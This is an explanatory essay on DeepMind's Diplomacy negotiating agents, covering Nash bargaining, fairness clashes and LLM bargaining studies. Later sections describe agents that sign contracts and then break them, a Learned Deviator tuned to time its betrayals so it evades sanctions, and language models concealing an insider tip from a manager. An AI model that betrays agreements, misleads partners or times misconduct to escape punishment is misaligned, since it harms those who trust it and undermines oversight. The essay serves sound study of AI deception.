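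France now has to decide which contract to offer. The one that is best for France may be one that Germany would refuse, and the one that is best for Germany would waste an opportunity. Kramár and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If *v*_F and *v*_G are the two players' chances of winning under a contract, and *d*_F and *d*_G are their chances without one, the contract's score is

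(*v*_F − *d*_F) × (*v*_G − *d*_G),

or zero if either side would fail to gain.

Suppose that without a deal France has a 0.15 chance of winning and Germany has a 0.10 chance. The algorithm has found three contracts.

| Contract | France's chance | Germany's chance | France's gain | Germany's gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.0012 |
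| C | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0 |

France offers contract B. Contract C gives the two players the highest combined chance of winning, 0.34, but Germany would be worse off than without a deal and has no reason to sign. Contracts A and B both give a combined chance of 0.32, but the product is higher for B because it divides the gains more evenly.

Nash showed that maximising the product of the two sides' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule never selects a deal if another would be better for both sides. It treats the two sides alike if their situations are alike. Removing a rejected deal doesn't change the result. The result also doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, since doubling all of Germany's gains doubles every product and leaves their order the same. The proof assumes that players can also agree to draw lots between deals. The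 agents choose from a finite list, so the theorem doesn't fully apply to them, but Kramár and colleagues also had a practical reason to use the rule, since a balanced offer is more likely to be accepted.

Fairness here applies only between the two players who sign the contract, and the algorithm gives no weight to the other players' losses. Only one player can win outright, so a contract that raises both France's and Germany's chances of winning lowers the combined chances of the other five.

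### What a player can get elsewhere

The score depends on the no-deal values, also called BATNAs ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). At first the algorithm estimates them by letting France and Germany each choose the best action for itself. If Germany can make a deal with Italy instead, this estimate is too low for Germany.

If such a deal would give Germany a 0.13 chance of winning, Germany should refuse any French offer worth less than that, which rules out contract A at 0.12. Contract B still benefits both sides, but Germany's gain shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01, and its score falls from 0.0012 to 0.0003. With only these three contracts to choose from, France still offers B.

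A longer list could change France's offer. For example, it might include a contract D that gives France 0.16 and Germany 0.17. If Germany's no-deal value is 0.10, D scores 0.01 × 0.07 = 0.0007, less than A or B. If the value is 0.13, D scores 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, more than B. Germany's option of working with Italy would then lead France to offer Germany a better deal, even if Germany never works with Italy.

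But Italy may have a better offer from Austria, in which case Germany can't count on getting 0.13. Every player's alternatives depend on everyone else's, so the algorithm simulates the whole market for deals. In each round, it finds the highest-scoring contract between every pair of players, given the current no-deal values. It then revises its estimate of what each player could get without a particular partner, based on that player's best deal with anyone else. It moves the values only part of the way towards the new estimates, because otherwise several players might switch to the same attractive partner in one round and away in the next.

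Kramár and colleagues compare this procedure to a model by Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2010), in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, of markets where traders repeatedly revise their offers based on their best alternatives. Bayati and colleagues proved that if a balanced outcome exists, in which every pair of partners divides its gains as Nash bargaining would, the offers quickly settle there. This is encouraging but doesn't guarantee the same result in Diplomacy, because the traders can divide the proceeds of a deal however they like, while Diplomacy players can't hand over part of their chance of winning.

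After the simulation, France proposes to each of the other players the contract with the highest Nash score. Once all the offers are out, it scores every contract that involves it and keeps the higher-scoring of the two with each partner. From these, it chooses the partner whose contract gives France the best chance of winning. If no contract has a positive score, France chooses the one that is best for itself among those that still improve on its own no-deal value. It then checks whether it would accept both contracts with its chosen partner, and says so if it would.

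### Results against silent agents

Kramár and colleagues mixed negotiators with silent agents, from one negotiator and six silent agents to six negotiators and one silent agent. They measured how often each kind won across 10,000 games. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, as one would expect, since each had more possible partners.

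The comparison isolates the effect of negotiation well because both kinds of agent use the same networks and, when they have no contract, choose their orders by Sampled Best Response. Better judgement of positions therefore can't explain the negotiators' success. The negotiators also had the sound strategy that Loeb thought negotiation needs and that the early hand-written programs lacked.

The figure of 2.49 probably reflects a large loss for the silent agent more than a large gain for each negotiator. If it comes from games with six negotiators and one silent agent, as the trend implies, and the seven chances of winning add up to 100%, then the silent agent wins about 6% of games and each negotiator about 16%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so each negotiator gains less than two percentage points, while the silent agent loses more than half of its normal share. If all seven negotiated,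 they would again average 14.3%. The experiment shows that being left out of agreements greatly reduces an agent's chance of winning. It cannot show that agreements make the players better off as a group, because one player can gain only if another loses.

Propose-Choose probably gave the larger advantage because players could match an attack with the support it needed. Kramár and colleagues point out that the two experiments also used different types of contract, and that Mutual Proposal might do better with contracts other than peace. Under Propose-Choose, the negotiators also ignored silent players when choosing partners, so they didn't waste their one choice on someone who could not accept.

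### Limits of the contracts

Every contract is between two players, so three agents can't sign a joint plan to attack the leading player. Under Propose-Choose, an agent can't even make separate contracts with two allies in the same turn. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a summary for general readers, leaves more sophisticated protocols to future research.

The one-turn limit rules out another common kind of bargain. France can't promise to help Germany take a supply centre next year in return for help now. The two can sign a new contract each turn, but a player who gives help first has no guarantee of getting anything back.

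Players also can't pay each other to even out a lopsided deal. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) contrasts DeepMind's approach with contracts that use side payments to reward players for keeping their commitments. In a business negotiation, a plan like contract C could go ahead if the side that gained most compensated the other, but the Diplomacy agents have to give it up.

The networks stayed fixed throughout the experiments, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that designing the moves and the negotiation separately is a limitation. The value network, for example, learned to judge positions from games without contracts, so it may undervalue a position that is useful mainly for the deals it could lead to. Agents that learned to move and negotiate together might find such positions and play differently from the start.

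### Agents with different ideas of fairness

All the negotiators run the same algorithm. When France estimates how much Germany would gain from a contract, it uses the same value network and scoring rule as Germany. The agents still sometimes misjudge each other because each relies on random samples, but they all use the same standard for a good deal, which agents from different developers might not.

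Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) had described this problem a year earlier in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They were concerned about companies that train negotiating systems separately and then have them negotiate with each other. They define a bargaining problem as a game with several equilibria, none of which can be improved on for both players, where the players disagree about which one is best. Most research on cooperation used games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which it is clear what cooperating means. In a bargaining problem, two players may both want to cooperate and still fail because they have different ideas of a fair outcome.

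Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together. A Bach concert is worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, a Stravinsky concert is worth 2 to each, and going alone is worth nothing. Maximising the total value selects Bach, with 5 against 4. Maximising the value to the worse-off friend selects Stravinsky. The Nash rule maximises the product of the two values, which is 4 for either concert. Tossing a coin between the concerts gives the friends 3 and 1.5 on average, with a product of 4.5, so the Nash rule selects the coin toss. Each rule is defensible, but if the friends follow different ones and can't agree, they may end up at different concerts.

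Stastny and colleagues tested this with learning agents in four small two-player games. Two of the games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, had only one sensible way to cooperate, and separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two, the players could cooperate in several ways that favoured different sides. Separately trained agents with the same idea of fairness did slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair, and those with different ideas of fairness did much worse.

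In one of these games, two players move around a grid collecting coins. They earn the most in total by collecting certain coins together, but this benefits one of them more. An agent that cares about equality therefore expects the disadvantaged player to take an extra coin alone now and then. An agent trained to maximise the total sometimes treated this as cheating and punished it, so the two agents came into conflict over fairness even though both were trying to cooperate.

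DeepMind's negotiators could have the same problem under Propose-Choose. Suppose France and Germany can choose between two contracts. The first raises France's chance of winning by 8 percentage points and Germany's by 2, and the second raises them by 4 and 3. A French agent using the Nash rule would choose the first, because the product of the two gains is 16 rather than 12. A German agent that maximised the smaller gain would choose the second, because that gain is 3 points rather than 2. If each insisted on its choice, they would have no contract and neither would gain anything.

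The protocol partly addresses this by letting players mark both contracts as acceptable, in which case the program chooses one at random. This would work if the German agent accepted any contract that left it better off. It would not help if Germany rejected unequal deals even when it would gain from them, or if its different way of scoring led it to choose another partner. Kramár and colleagues did not report any games between agents with different bargaining rules, so nobody knows how much of the negotiators' advantage would remain in such games.

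Stastny and colleagues proposed a more flexible agent that has a list of acceptable fairness rules. If its partner seems to be following another rule on the list, the agent may switch to that rule, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of its rules. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. But a partner can exploit this flexibility. If an agent would accept either the largest total or a more equal split, a partner that accepts only the more equal split will get it. Developers who expect their agents to meet flexible ones therefore have a reason to build stubborn agents, and two stubborn agents may fail to agree.

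These experiments also assumed that both players knew exactly what each outcome was worth to the other. DeepMind's Diplomacy agents estimate this well because they share a value network. Agents without a shared network would have to guess, so their negotiations could fail even if they agreed about fairness.

There is some evidence that agents built around the Nash rule can bargain with strangers. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2023), Li, Lanctot and colleagues had agents play a bargaining game against people, who earned real money for their points. The agents had learned without data from human play. In the game, two players divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs, and each knows only what the items are worth to them. They have ten turns to agree, and get nothing if they fail.

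People reached a deal with each other in 99.8% of 483 games and with the agents in 96.2% of 547 games. Among the agents, the best joint results came from one that Li and colleagues had selected for fairness and that searched for moves using the product of both players' points. It and its human partners averaged 6.69 points, compared with 6.93 for pairs of people, a difference within the margin of error. The most competitive agent and its partners averaged 5.30.

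But the fair agent earned less than its human partners, 5.98 points to their 7.39. A more selfish agent earned 6.50 and its partners 5.86. This fits the warning from Stastny and colleagues that being easy to agree with puts an agent at a disadvantage. A refusal also mattered less in this game than in Propose-Choose, because the players could keep making offers. Li and colleagues had selected a second product-based agent for cooperation, but it did worse with people than with copies of itself. They suggest that it had adapted too closely to habits the agents developed among themselves.

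More recent evidence comes from language models, which are built by different companies and already bargain with one another in experiments. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), most models reached deals more often with models from their own series. GPT-4o, for instance, had a higher deal rate with other GPT models than with models from other series in four of five markets. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a deliberately difficult test with three agents representing an East Asian, a South Asian religious and a modern Western community. Their norms conflicted, and without an arbitrator they did not agree on a solution.

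Newer models usually reach an agreement in ordinary buying and selling, but *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tested them on 160 tasks, found that they had difficulty reaching a good one. Claude reached an agreement that could not have been improved for both sides in only 21.2% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. For both models, fewer than one in ten agreements met this standard and were also fair. Models may agree so readily partly because they don't insist on much. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared three kinds of player in the same trading game. Language models accepted most offers, people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, and programs that calculated their best expected profit often refused.

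If agents accept almost any offer, differences between them affect who gains rather than whether they agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max as buyers and sellers. Swapping the models' roles changed the division of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points, while differences in the two sides' patience changed it by about 35 points.

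## Agents that break their contracts

In the experiments with binding contracts, the program enforced every agreement by removing the forbidden orders from a player's choices. The rules of Diplomacy do not enforce agreements, so Kramár and colleagues next lifted this restriction for some players, which they call deviators. Deviators offer and accept contracts exactly as the honest negotiators do, but can then order any legal move. The honest negotiators still keep their contracts and assume that their partners will do the same.

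Agents that assume their partners will keep a contract are exposed if a partner breaks it. When Germany makes peace with France, it stops allowing for a French attack in its forecasts. It then has less reason to keep an army in Munich and may send it east against Austria. Peace helps Germany by freeing that army, but an empty Munich also gives France more to gain from attacking.

Some contracts need no enforcement because each side's agreed move is its best response to the other's, so neither can gain by breaking the agreement. But the agents' bargaining methods don't search for such contracts. They estimate how well the players will do if both keep the contract, without accounting for what either could gain by breaking it.

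### Two kinds of deviator

The Simple Deviator signs a contract and then chooses its orders by Sampled Best Response as if it had signed nothing. It ignores its partner's promise as well as its own, so it still prepares for attacks that its partner can't make. It can also keep a contract by accident, if the contract allows the move it prefers. This is more likely with a peace contract, which allows many moves, than under the Propose-Choose protocol, where the contract fixes every order.

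The Conditional Deviator makes use of its partner's promise. After signing, it chooses its orders in four steps:

1. Draw several forecasts of the other players' orders. For players who have a contract with the deviator, draw only orders that the contract allows.
2. Draw candidate orders for the deviator from its ordinary policy network, ignoring its contracts, and find the candidate with the highest average value across the forecasts. Call it *c*.
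3. Draw a second set of candidates that respect all of the deviator's contracts, and find the best of these against the same forecasts. Call it *c*′.
4. Play *c* if its estimated value is higher than that of *c*′. Otherwise, play *c*′.

The deviator's expected gain from ignoring its contracts is therefore

φ = Q(*c*) − Q(*c*′),

where Q is the average estimate of its chance of winning. It plays *c* whenever φ is above zero. This usually means breaking a contract, although the unrestricted candidates can include permitted moves too.

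Suppose France is a deviator with an army in Burgundy and has just made peace with Germany. Its best move under the contract is to send the army to Belgium, which is empty. Its best move that breaks the contract is to attack Munich. The table gives invented estimates of France's chance of winning.

| French move | Germany keeps the peace | Germany attacks Burgundy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgundy to Belgium (permitted) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
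| Burgundy to Munich (forbidden) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

A Conditional Deviator assumes Germany will keep the peace, so it uses only the first column of estimates. Attacking Munich is worth 0.21 and moving to Belgium 0.18, so φ is 0.03 and France breaks the contract. A Simple Deviator ignores the contract. If it thinks Germany is equally likely to attack or stay peaceful, it compares the averages and goes to Belgium. It keeps its promise by accident and misses the chance to take Munich.

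The Conditional Deviator would attack even for a gain of 0.001. It doesn't account for losing Germany's trust, because its value network was trained on games without contracts and so could not learn the value of a reputation for keeping them.

### Results against honest negotiators

Kramár and colleagues tested each kind of deviator under both protocols, in games with one to six deviators and honest negotiators in the remaining places. They ran 10,000 games in each setting and divided the deviators' average win rate by that of the negotiators. Even Simple Deviators won significantly more often than honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

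How much such a ratio changes each player's share of wins depends on how many players deviate. An equal share among seven players would be about 14.3%. A single deviator that wins twice as often as each of six honest negotiators wins 25% of games, and one that wins three times as often wins 33%. With six deviators and one honest negotiator, the same ratios give each deviator 15% to 16%, only slightly above an equal share, while the negotiator's share falls to between 5% and 8%.

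Deviators can also sign contracts with each other. A Conditional Deviator cannot recognise another, so it assumes that this partner will comply too. Two of them can agree to peace, and then each can leave a province open to attack the other. As the number of deviators grows, more of their contracts are with each other, and their forecasts become less reliable.

Since both sides use the same networks and bargain in the same way, the deviators must gain because a contract restricts their partners but not them. This helps even the Simple Deviator, which doesn't try to exploit it. Suppose a Simple Deviator playing France has made peace with Germany. Germany won't attack France that turn, whether or not France takes this into account. Germany may also have left Munich open, so if France happens to attack there, the attack is more likely to succeed.

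Under Propose-Choose, the Simple Deviator can waste its partner's help. If France is the deviator, Germany might support a French move into Belgium that France never orders. France still benefits from Germany's promise, because the German unit giving the support can't attack France that turn. Germany's other rivals benefit too, because Germany has spent part of its turn supporting a move that didn't happen.

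The honest negotiators in these games never learn from a betrayal. Orders become public every turn, so Germany could see that France had attacked Munich despite their contract, but its program doesn't check. It can sign another peace contract with France on the next turn and again assume that France will keep it. The deviators therefore lose little by ignoring the future. These results show how much an agent can gain from partners who trust it unconditionally. The gain could be much smaller against partners who stop cooperating or retaliate.

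### Whether this is deception

Kramár and colleagues write that their honest negotiators are vulnerable to peers who make "false promises", and Bachrach and Kramár warn of agents that can "misrepresent their intentions". It isn't obvious that the deviators have any intentions, so whether they deceive their partners depends on whether deception has to be intentional.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of deceiving someone is intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. In one of the entry's examples, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. He believes her, but many philosophers would say she misled him without deceiving him, because she made an honest mistake.

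The deviators' lack of ordinary language doesn't rule out deception. Lying, as traditionally defined, requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but deception doesn't require any statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as though going on holiday in order to catch a thief. A Diplomacy player could similarly move an army away from a border to make a neighbour feel safe.

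Both deviators choose contracts the way the honest negotiators do, selecting ones that would improve their chances if both sides kept them. Neither signs a contract in order to create a false belief. The Conditional Deviator works out whether breaking a contract would help it only after it has signed. A program that planned its betrayals would look for contracts it could gain from breaking, such as one that drew the German army out of Munich. The Conditional Deviator forecasts Germany's orders, which is enough to work out that an attack on Munich will succeed, but it has no representation of what Germany believes.

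*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a more permissive view of mental states, on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, the Conditional Deviator may well believe that Germany will keep the peace, because that helps to predict its attack. But supposing that it also wants to mislead Germany doesn't improve the prediction, because it would offer the same contract to a partner who knew exactly what it was going to do. So even on this view, the deviators don't seem to deceive intentionally.

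Other definitions of deception don't require intention. Biologists need such a definition because many animals mislead others without being able to plan it. For example, female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signals of another genus and eat the males that respond. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts a definition from research on animal signals to AI. Under this definition, the signaller doesn't need to intend or believe anything, but the receiver must respond in a way that benefits the signaller. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), also leaves out intention. It defines deception as signalling that leads the receiver to form false beliefs and act on them to the AI system's benefit.

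The deviators fit this definition. The signal is a contract, the receiver responds by leaving Munich open, and the deviator benefits by winning more games. The definition excludes honest mistakes like Steffi's, because she doesn't regularly gain from misinforming Paul.

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They argue that debates about whether AI systems have beliefs and goals should not delay work on the harm that false beliefs cause. One of their examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game *StarCraft II*, which distracted its opponents without using words, by sending troops to places it did not intend to attack. By this definition, the Diplomacy agents that break their contracts also deceive, since they systematically cause false expectations while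 trying to win.

One objection to this conclusion is that Germany's own programming misled it, because it would trust any player who signed a contract. But Germany would have allowed for a French attack if France hadn't signed, so the contract still caused the mistake. Similarly, the predator exploits male fireflies' built-in response to a signal.

The other objection is that Diplomacy players know promises aren't binding. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think a person can lie only in a context where speakers vouch for the truth of what they say, and negotiation may not be such a context. This is a reasonable defence of a human player who betrays an experienced opponent. It is less convincing here, because the honest negotiators play as if contracts were binding and can't discount a promise from an opponent who might break it.

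However, a definition based only on effects treats the two deviators alike, although they work differently. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like a cover-up even though the two tosses are independent. The Simple Deviator also chooses its moves without regard to its contracts. Unlike the coin-tossing system, it regularly profits from breaking them, but that profit plays no part in its choice. The Conditional Deviator, by contrast, attacks Munich because it expects Germany to keep the contract.

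Shkolnikov suggests testing whether a system's behaviour depends on whether it can mislead someone. In one experiment, language models played a trading system that had received an inside tip, and a manager asked about it. Gemma 4 26B's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen 3.6 27B's was 13 points higher. For positively worded questions, the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but for negatively worded ones it was only 8 points and 1 point.

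One could run a similar test on the Conditional Deviator by telling it that Germany expected the attack and would defend Munich. Its estimate of the attack's value would fall, and it might move to Belgium instead. But it would have offered Germany the same contract in either case, because its negotiating method doesn't depend on what Germany expects. Although its moves take advantage of Germany's trust, it doesn't offer contracts to gain that trust.

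DeepMind's researchers also wrote the rule for breaking contracts. Shkolnikov compares such cases to a person reading out a misleading script that someone else wrote. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. This distinction mattered in another version of the trading experiment, in which Shkolnikov gave both models a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, with or without instructions on how to conceal it. Adding the instructions raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving the goal and reason alone.

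The deviators had the tactic from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that agents will discover it for themselves. But their advantage was two- to threefold, and an agent that learned by trial and error to win against partners who trust every contract would have a strong incentive to break its own. The experiment shows AI agents deceiving each other only if a systematic effect is enough to count as deception, in which case it also measures how much the deceivers gain. If deception requires intention, the experiment shows only that such trusting agents are easy to exploit.

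## Punishing broken contracts, and an agent tuned to evade punishment

The honest negotiators were easy to exploit because they never checked whether a partner had kept its contract. Kramár and colleagues therefore built two kinds of "defensive agents" that do check. A defensive agent negotiates and moves exactly like an honest negotiator until a partner breaks a contract with it, then treats that partner differently for the rest of the game. It still gets the full benefit of negotiating with partners who keep their contracts.

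### Shunning and sanctioning

If a player breaks a contract with a Binary Negotiator, the agent never makes another contract with that player. Suppose Germany is a Binary Negotiator, and France makes peace with it and then attacks Munich. Germany stops offering peace to France. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, it also never again chooses a contract with France.

This deprives France of a partner and makes Germany harder to surprise. Without a contract, Germany again includes a possible French attack in its forecasts and is less likely to leave Munich empty.

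Bachrach and Kramár call shunning "a mild reaction". Their stronger defence is the Sanctioning Agent, which also tries to stop the other player from winning. After a French breach, Germany no longer looks for the move that gives it the best chance of winning. It looks for the move with the highest value of

*V*_G − α*V*_F,

where *V*_G and *V*_F are the estimated chances of Germany and France after the move, averaged over the forecasts as before. The number α sets how much Germany cares about harming France. At zero, Germany plays like an honest negotiator, and as α grows, Germany cares less and less about its own chances. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1.

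Suppose Germany is choosing between an attack on Austria and an attack on France. The estimates are invented.

| German move | Germany's chance | France's chance | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Austria | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Attack France | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

An honest negotiator would attack Austria, but a Sanctioning Agent attacks France, losing one percentage point itself and taking eight from France. With these numbers, Germany would attack France for any α above 0.125. At α = 1, it would accept losing almost eight points to take eight from France.

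The other five players also gain from the sanction. Their combined chance of winning is 0.64 if Germany attacks Austria and 0.73 if it attacks France. They receive both the eight points that France loses and the one that Germany gives up. Because the seven chances add up to 1, Germany's score can also be written as

2*V*_G + (the combined chance of the other five) − 1.

When α is 1, a Sanctioning Agent therefore ranks its moves as if a win by any of the five bystanders were worth half as much as its own.

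If several players have broken contracts with Germany, Germany subtracts the chances of all of them from its score. The sanction also affects its negotiations, because Germany uses the same score to decide whether to offer peace and which contract to choose. It may choose a contract with Italy partly because the contract would hurt France. Under Propose-Choose, however, it doesn't design its own offers to hurt France. Sanctioning Agents always keep their own contracts.

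### How many agents have to punish

Kramár and colleagues tested both defences against Conditional Deviators, which break a contract whenever they expect even a slight gain. Each seven-player game had one to six deviators, with defenders in the remaining seats. Against honest negotiators, these deviators had won two to three times as often as their opponents. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced this advantage and in some mixtures won more often than the deviators, but the deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better. In games where they outnumbered the deviators (those with up to three deviators), a Sanctioning Agent won much more often than a deviator.

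It makes sense that numbers matter so much. A lone deviator that breaks contracts with all six opponents ends up with nobody to negotiate with, like the silent agent among six negotiators in the earlier experiment. If the six are Sanctioning Agents, they will also accept losses to hold it back. With six deviators and one Sanctioning Agent, each deviator faces at most one opponent that retaliates, and it can keep making contracts with the other five deviators, which don't react when it breaks them.

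A lone Binary Negotiator has the opposite problem. Once all six deviators have broken contracts with it, it has no partners left. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, a study of how punishment could have evolved, makes the general point that cooperators who withdraw from cheats avoid exploitation but also give up the benefits of cooperating.

Sanctions lose their effect altogether when there is nobody left to favour. If all six opponents have broken contracts with Germany, it subtracts all of their chances from its own. These add up to 1 − *V*_G, so Germany's score is

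*V*_G − (1 − *V*_G) = 2*V*_G − 1,

which is highest for the move that gives Germany the best chance of winning. Only one player can win, so harming everyone else equally is the same as helping oneself.

Players may also lose less by punishing when several do it together. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models this for groups of early humans. When *n* people punish a free-rider together, each has an expected loss of *k*/*n*^a, where *k* is the expected loss from punishing alone and *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, two punishers each lose a quarter of *k*, so their total loss is half that of a lone punisher. The same can happen in Diplomacy, where an attack that would fail alone may succeed with another victim's support.

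Each of DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents starts to punish a partner as soon as that partner breaks a contract with it, whether or not other agents will join in. In the model by Boyd and colleagues, punishers first signal that they are willing to act, at a small loss to themselves, and punish only if enough others have signalled too. This protects them while they are rare. Boyd and colleagues found that people who always punish alone could not establish themselves in a population without punishers unless cooperation was extremely valuable, while those who waited for enough support could survive once they had become common enough. If Sanctioning Agents also waited for support, they might do better in games with many deviators, but nobody would punish a deviator whose victim had no support.

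### The Learned Deviator

A Conditional Deviator does badly against Sanctioning Agents partly because it breaks contracts for tiny gains early on and then faces retaliation for the rest of the game. Kramár and colleagues wanted to know how well a more patient deviator would do. Since a defensive agent never makes another contract with a player who has broken one, a deviator can betray each partner only once and has to choose the right moment.

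Their Learned Deviator starts the game as an honest negotiator. On each turn, it calculates two numbers. One is φ, the immediate gain from ignoring its contracts, which it works out in the same way as the Conditional Deviator. The other is ψ, which estimates how much it has to fear from retaliation. If France is the deviator, it calculates ψ as follows:

1. Find the best French move that ignores France's contracts, and estimate every player's chance of winning after that move.
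2. Among the players who have a contract with France this turn, find the one with the highest chance. Suppose this is Germany.
3. Add up the chances of the remaining five players, which come to 1 − *V*_F − *V*_G.
4. Take the smaller of Germany's chance and this sum.

In symbols,

ψ = min(*V*_G, 1 − *V*_F − *V*_G).

The table gives three invented positions after a French breach.

| Position | France | Germany | Other five | ψ |
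|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even game | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| France far ahead | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Germany far ahead | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The chance of winning serves as a measure of strength here, because a player who is likely to win usually has many well-placed units to attack with. Germany could do France a lot of damage in the even game, but is too weak to do much when France is far ahead.

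ψ is also low when Germany is far ahead, even though Germany could then easily hurt France. Kramár and colleagues reason that a dominant player may already have good reason to hold France back, so France has less to lose by provoking it. The scoring formula supports this. If only France and Germany can still win, their chances add up to 1, so Germany's best move for harming France is also its best move for winning, and a grudge would not change how it plays.

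The formula also makes betrayal easier for a player who is close to winning. The smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum, so ψ can't exceed (1 − *V*_F)/2. If France has a 60% chance of winning, ψ is at most 0.20, however the other players divide the remaining 40%.

The Learned Deviator keeps all its contracts until the first turn on which φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. It then plays as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. Suppose the thresholds are 0.02 for φ and 0.10 for ψ, and France could gain 0.03 by attacking Munich. France would keep the peace in the even game but attack in the other two positions.

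The Learned Deviator learns only these two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues set them with a grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best one. For each combination, one Learned Deviator played more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents. To save computing time, the agents considered half as many forecasts and candidate moves as in the earlier experiments. The table shows the results for the best thresholds under each protocol.

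| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of a breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The Learned Deviator's 1.7% advantage is tiny. If every game has a winner, it wins about 14.5% of games instead of the equal share of 14.3%. The advantage may not be real, because over 40,000 games chance alone gives the ratio a margin of error of almost three percentage points, if each game counts as won or lost. Choosing the best of many combinations of thresholds also tends to favour lucky ones. But well-chosen thresholds should not leave the agent worse off than an honest one, because it can always set the threshold for φ so high that it never breaks a contract.

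### How honest the agent became

Kramár and colleagues conclude that sanctions make communication between the agents almost entirely truthful. The share of kept contracts supports this, but it is a poor measure of how often a partner is seriously betrayed, because the agents make so many contracts. For example, an agent that made one contract a turn in 100-turn games and broke one contract every five games would keep 499 out of 500, or 99.8%, but would still betray someone in one game out of five.

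Kramár and colleagues report that the Learned Deviator broke its contracts in only a few games. Under Mutual Proposal, it won about 14.5% of all games and 53.1% of the games with a breach. These win rates imply that at most about 27% of games had a breach, since otherwise its wins in those games alone would exceed its total.

The breaches come at important moments, about four fifths of the way through the game on average. By then the Learned Deviator's chance of winning is already well above one in seven, so the breach explains only part of why it wins more than half of these games. Until its first breach, it plays exactly like the six Sanctioning Agents, so any advantage over them must come from games in which it breaks a contract. Taking the 1.7% advantage at face value, it wins an extra 0.2% of all games. If it breaks contracts in one game out of ten, that is about two extra wins per hundred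 games with a breach, and it would have won about 51% of those games without breaking a contract. If it breaks contracts in only one game out of fifty, it would have won about 43%.

People who play Diplomacy also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues find the resemblance striking and suggest that the game's design rewards this strategy for both people and programs.

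The results show that the threat of sanctions can change when an agent breaks its promises, but they don't show that the agent has come to prefer honesty. On every turn, it calculates how much it would gain by cheating. If Kramár and colleagues had tuned it against honest negotiators who never retaliate, the search would probably have produced much lower thresholds, because constant cheating had worked so well against those negotiators.

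A more capable agent might also find better ways around the sanctions. Once the Learned Deviator has broken one contract, it breaks contracts with anyone whenever it expects even a slight gain, which can turn all six opponents against it. But a Sanctioning Agent reacts only to breaches of its own contracts, so a cleverer deviator could betray one weak partner and stay honest with the other five, who would still trust it. The grid search could not find this strategy because it varied only the two thresholds. The small advantage in these experiments is therefore a lower estimate of what an agent could gain by evading sanctions.

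### Whether agents would keep punishing

The Sanctioning Agents in these experiments punished automatically. Their program permanently changed their goal after a breach. This makes the threat believable, but it also makes Germany keep sacrificing its own chances after the breach has already harmed it. In the earlier example, an agent whose only goal was to win would attack Austria.

Kramár and colleagues examined whether an agent in a population of Sanctioning Agents would gain by breaking contracts itself, or by giving up sanctions when these put it at a disadvantage. They found that the population was only near an equilibrium. A player could still gain a little by changing strategy, so agents that keep learning may slowly become less cooperative.

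Punishing players who break contracts benefits everyone else. In the earlier example, Germany loses one percentage point by attacking France, while five bystanders gain nine between them. An Italian player who keeps its contracts but never punishes anyone benefits from German sanctions without sharing Germany's loss. This is called a second-order free-rider problem because players free-ride on the solution to the first problem, cheating. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who don't punish can gradually replace those who do, until there are too few punishers to deter cheats.

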